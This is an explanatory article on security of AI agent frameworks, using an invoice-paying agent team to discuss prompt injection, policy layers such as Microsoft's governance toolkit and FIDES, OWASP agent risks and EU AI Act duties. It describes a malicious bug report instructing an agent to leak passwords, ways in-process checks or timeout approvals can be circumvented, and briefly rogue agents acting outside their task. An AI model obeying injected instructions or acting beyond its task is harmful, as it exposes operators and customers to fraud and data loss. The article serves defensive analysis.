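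LangChain applies the same view when it decides which security reports to accept. In its program on the bug-reporting platform Intigriti, it says that frameworks are not designed to protect against a manipulated model, so prompt injection doesn't count as a vulnerability unless an attacker uses it to exploit a flaw in the framework's code. Faults in a developer's own code and deliberately insecure settings are also out of scope. This is a reasonable way to divide the work of fixing bugs. The program also excludes templates and examples, which is harder to defend because developers copy them. The bug that Chen and colleagues found in an NVIDIA example could have spread through such copying.

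Critics reply that many people never change a default, so whoever chooses it decides how most systems behave. Langflow's automatic login and the large share of MCP servers that offer their tools without authentication support this view. Both are only indirect evidence about the five frameworks in the table, because a developer writing code with those frameworks has more chances to notice a missing control than someone who installs a finished server.

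Microsoft says Agent Framework has no length or rate limits because it can't know what is reasonable for each application. That justifies letting developers choose the final value, but it doesn't justify leaving out a default. OpenAI doesn't know what each application needs either, yet its SDK stops a run that exceeds the default turn limit and raises an error, and developers who need more turns can change the limit.

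A default that is too strict causes an error that the developer sees during testing, but one that is too loose may cause a loss for a supplier or customer who had no say in the choice of framework. This argues for strict defaults, though not for every control. If a framework required approval for every tool call, clerks would soon approve everything, or the developer would switch approvals off. A framework also can't distinguish a function that reads the ledger from one that pays a bill unless someone labels them. It could, however, refuse to start until the developer had stated whether each tool needs approval.

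### Policy layers around the framework

A company can also add a separate policy layer, a program that checks each action against written rules before the framework carries it out. *Governance at the Speed of Agents* (Siddique, 2026) describes Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source project that connects to Agent Framework through middleware. The toolkit checks tool calls, access to resources and messages between agents, and Siddique says each check takes less than a tenth of a millisecond.

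For a team of agents, the orchestrator first declares the actions it plans to take. A person or a program approves the plan, and the toolkit compares each later action with it. The orchestrator can pass part of the approved plan to another agent but can't add to the plan. This narrows the other agent's permissions, a feature most frameworks lack. In the invoice team, the orchestrator could declare a single payment of 1,480 euros and give the mail reader permission only to search the mailbox.

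Several details weaken the protection:

- The toolkit has three responses to an unplanned action. "Hard-block" refuses it and "log-only" records it. "Soft-block" lets the action proceed, lowers the agent's trust score and raises an alert. Siddique's sample code uses "soft-block" for an orchestrator that can transfer funds.
- Shared limits can act late. In another sample, three agents report 40, 35 and 30 calls against a joint limit of 100. The toolkit slows them down only after the total has reached 105.
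- The toolkit runs in the same process as the agents. This makes it fast, but an attacker who can run code in that process, as in the Langflow attacks, may be able to switch the checks off.
- Each entry in the toolkit's audit record depends mathematically on the earlier ones, which helps to reveal later changes. It can't show that an entry was true when the program wrote it, or that the program recorded everything.

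There is little evidence that the toolkit works. Siddique presents five demonstrations, including ones set in a loan office and a hospital, which can run without a live model. They show that the rules respond to prepared cases, but not how many real attacks the rules would stop or how much legitimate work they would block. The claim that the toolkit covers all ten of OWASP's main risks for agents probably means it has a feature for each. The article's legal notice says the samples are not production-ready security configurations.

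FIDES, another Microsoft layer, limits what an agent can do with the data it has read. It labels data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is, and the developer states which labels each tool accepts. In an example from Microsoft (2026), an agent that sorts software bug reports reads a malicious one containing an instruction to copy a file of passwords into a public comment. The agent can still read the file, but FIDES labels the contents as private and blocks the agent from posting them. It also blocks file changes triggered by text from the bug report.

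FIDES is a better defense against hostile content than a warning in the prompt because its refusals don't depend on a model recognizing the attack. They do require correct labels, so a developer who marked supplier mail as trustworthy would get no protection from attacks in it. The developer can also have FIDES ask a person instead of refusing, but this brings back the problem of clerks who approve too much. Microsoft still describes FIDES as experimental and offers it only for Python.

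Independent tests of such products are scarce. Lazer and colleagues did not test external policy engines in any depth, and the good results for ScopeGate and multi-CaMeL come from their own designers. Multi-CaMeL's designers also reported how much it lowered the task success rate. Buyers need that figure from vendors as well as the number of attacks blocked.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) provides a better example of testing. The researchers, from NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, repeatedly attacked NVIDIA's AI-Q research assistant with and without defenses and published 10,796 traces.

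| Type of run | Without defenses | With defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Security attacks | 2,596 | 2,600 |
| Attempts to elicit harmful content | 2,200 | 2,200 |

The remaining 1,200 traces come from additional attacks and harmless runs. Both companies sell safety products, but anyone can use the published traces to check their conclusions. The number of harmless runs, 200 in each half of the dataset, is too small to measure false alarms precisely. Even if the defenses blocked none of 200 harmless runs, the true rate could be as high as about

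3 / 200 = 1.5%

at the usual 95% confidence level. For a company that makes 50,000 payments a year, that could mean 750 wrongly blocked invoices.

### Lists of risks

The most widely used checklist is the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, released it in December 2025. The table applies each risk to the invoice team. The last column is a judgment based on how such failures happen and is not part of OWASP's list.

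| Risk | Example in the invoice team | Who can do most about it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | A supplier's mail redirects the team | Application developer |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | A misled bookkeeper uses its payment tool to pay a stranger | Application developer |
| Identity and privilege abuse | A payment runs with rights the clerk lacks | Application developer and operator |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | The company installs a tampered add-on | Add-on's publisher and operator |
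| Unexpected code execution | The server runs code hidden in a request | Framework's maintainers and operator |
| Memory and context poisoning | The team stores a false bank account | Application developer |
| Insecure communication between agents | A forged approval reaches the bookkeeper | Application developer |
| Cascading failures | One misread amount passes every check | Application developer |
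| Exploitation of human trust | A convincing explanation gets a clerk to approve a forgery | Application developer and operator |
| Rogue agents | An agent pursues a plan outside its task | Model's maker and operator |

The framework's maintainers have lead responsibility in only one row, which supports their view that much of security belongs to the application. They could make the work in several other rows easier, for example by having agents exchange signed messages by default. The list also doesn't show how well anyone has tested a framework. Lazer and colleagues linked their twelve experiments to six of the ten risks, but none to privilege abuse, the supply chain, cascading failures or human trust.

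Such lists are incomplete. In March 2026, Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 security frameworks (guidance documents, not software libraries) against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. OWASP's agent security work had the highest overall coverage, at 65.3%, and also scored highest for system design. A toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office scored highest for development and operation. Five threats were not covered by any of the documents.

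The figure of 65.3% probably sounds better than it is. The researchers used a three-point scale, and their averages suggest that it runs from 1 to 3. On such a scale, a document that ignored every threat would still get 1 point out of 3, or 33%. If 65.3% is a share of the maximum score, removing this floor gives

(3 × 0.653 − 1) / 2 = 48%

This reading would explain how the leading document can reach 65.3% even though, according to the paper, no document covers most of any one threat category. Average scores were lowest for unpredictable behavior (1.231) and data leakage (1.340), which are only about 12% and 17% without the floor.

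To build the list of threats, the researchers had a generative model propose about 1,700 based on a long description of agent systems, then had one certified specialist do the first review. They also told the model to leave out risks that publications from NIST, the US standards institute, already covered, so any NIST document would score badly against the list. The scores are therefore a weak basis for choosing one document over another.

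The list is more useful as a source of ideas. One of its threats is an approval request that counts as accepted if nobody answers in time. An attacker could submit a payment request on Friday evening, wait for a two-hour limit to pass and have the money before anyone returned on Monday. A company that adds a time limit to its approval step should treat silence as a rejection.

### Guidance from governments

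Governments are still working out what to recommend. Nguyen and colleagues wrote their study in response to NIST's January 2026 request for information on securing AI agents. In February, NIST began an initiative on standards for agents, alongside its work on agent identity. In August 2025, it had already proposed adapting its standard catalog of security controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and teams of agents. That proposal may be the most practical of these efforts, because many companies already organize their security around the catalog.

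Singapore's media and technology regulator published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises organizations to limit in advance what an agent can access, name the people accountable for it, and specify when a person must approve an action. This advice fits the evidence on approvals and permissions well. The guidance does not by itself bind private companies, but a customer can write it into a contract, and a court might consult it when deciding whether a company took reasonable care.

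### Who is answerable under the EU AI Act?

The European Union's AI Act creates binding duties and assigns most of them by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. A company that uses LangGraph to build its own team of agents to handle invoices, and then uses that team, is both provider and deployer. It can't treat LangChain as the team's provider just because LangChain wrote LangGraph.

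The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether individuals qualify for credit. A team of agents that pays invoices from business suppliers is probably not high-risk. The same agents could become high-risk if the company used them to rank job applications, even without any change to LangGraph, because the classification depends on the system's purpose.

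The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, make it record events automatically, design it so that people can oversee it, and protect it against attacks. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and normally keep the logs for at least six months. These duties correspond to several features in the table, including approvals and records, that most frameworks leave switched off. A company doesn't meet them just by using a framework that offers these features.

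Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and a company that supplies tools or components for it to agree in writing on the information and technical help the provider needs. It exempts suppliers that publish these components under a free and open-source license, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. OpenAI (2026) releases its Agents SDK under the open-source MIT license, so the exemption could cover the library, but it would not cover the GPT model that the agents call.

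The exemption may not cover open-source components that make money for their publisher. The Act's introductory text says such components should not benefit from the open-source exceptions, and it counts paid support and related software platforms as ways of making money. LangChain gives away its libraries and sells a hosted platform for running and monitoring them. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether that counts as making money from the libraries, because the introductory text guides how the Act is read but creates no duties of its own. A company that needs documentation for a high-risk system should have the vendor promise it in a contract, which is easier if the company already pays that vendor.

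The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products already subject to EU safety laws, such as medical devices. That gives a company building a hiring team about a year to add the missing controls. The Act will probably require few of these controls for the invoice team, so the company's contracts with its bank and suppliers will largely determine who pays for a wrong transfer.
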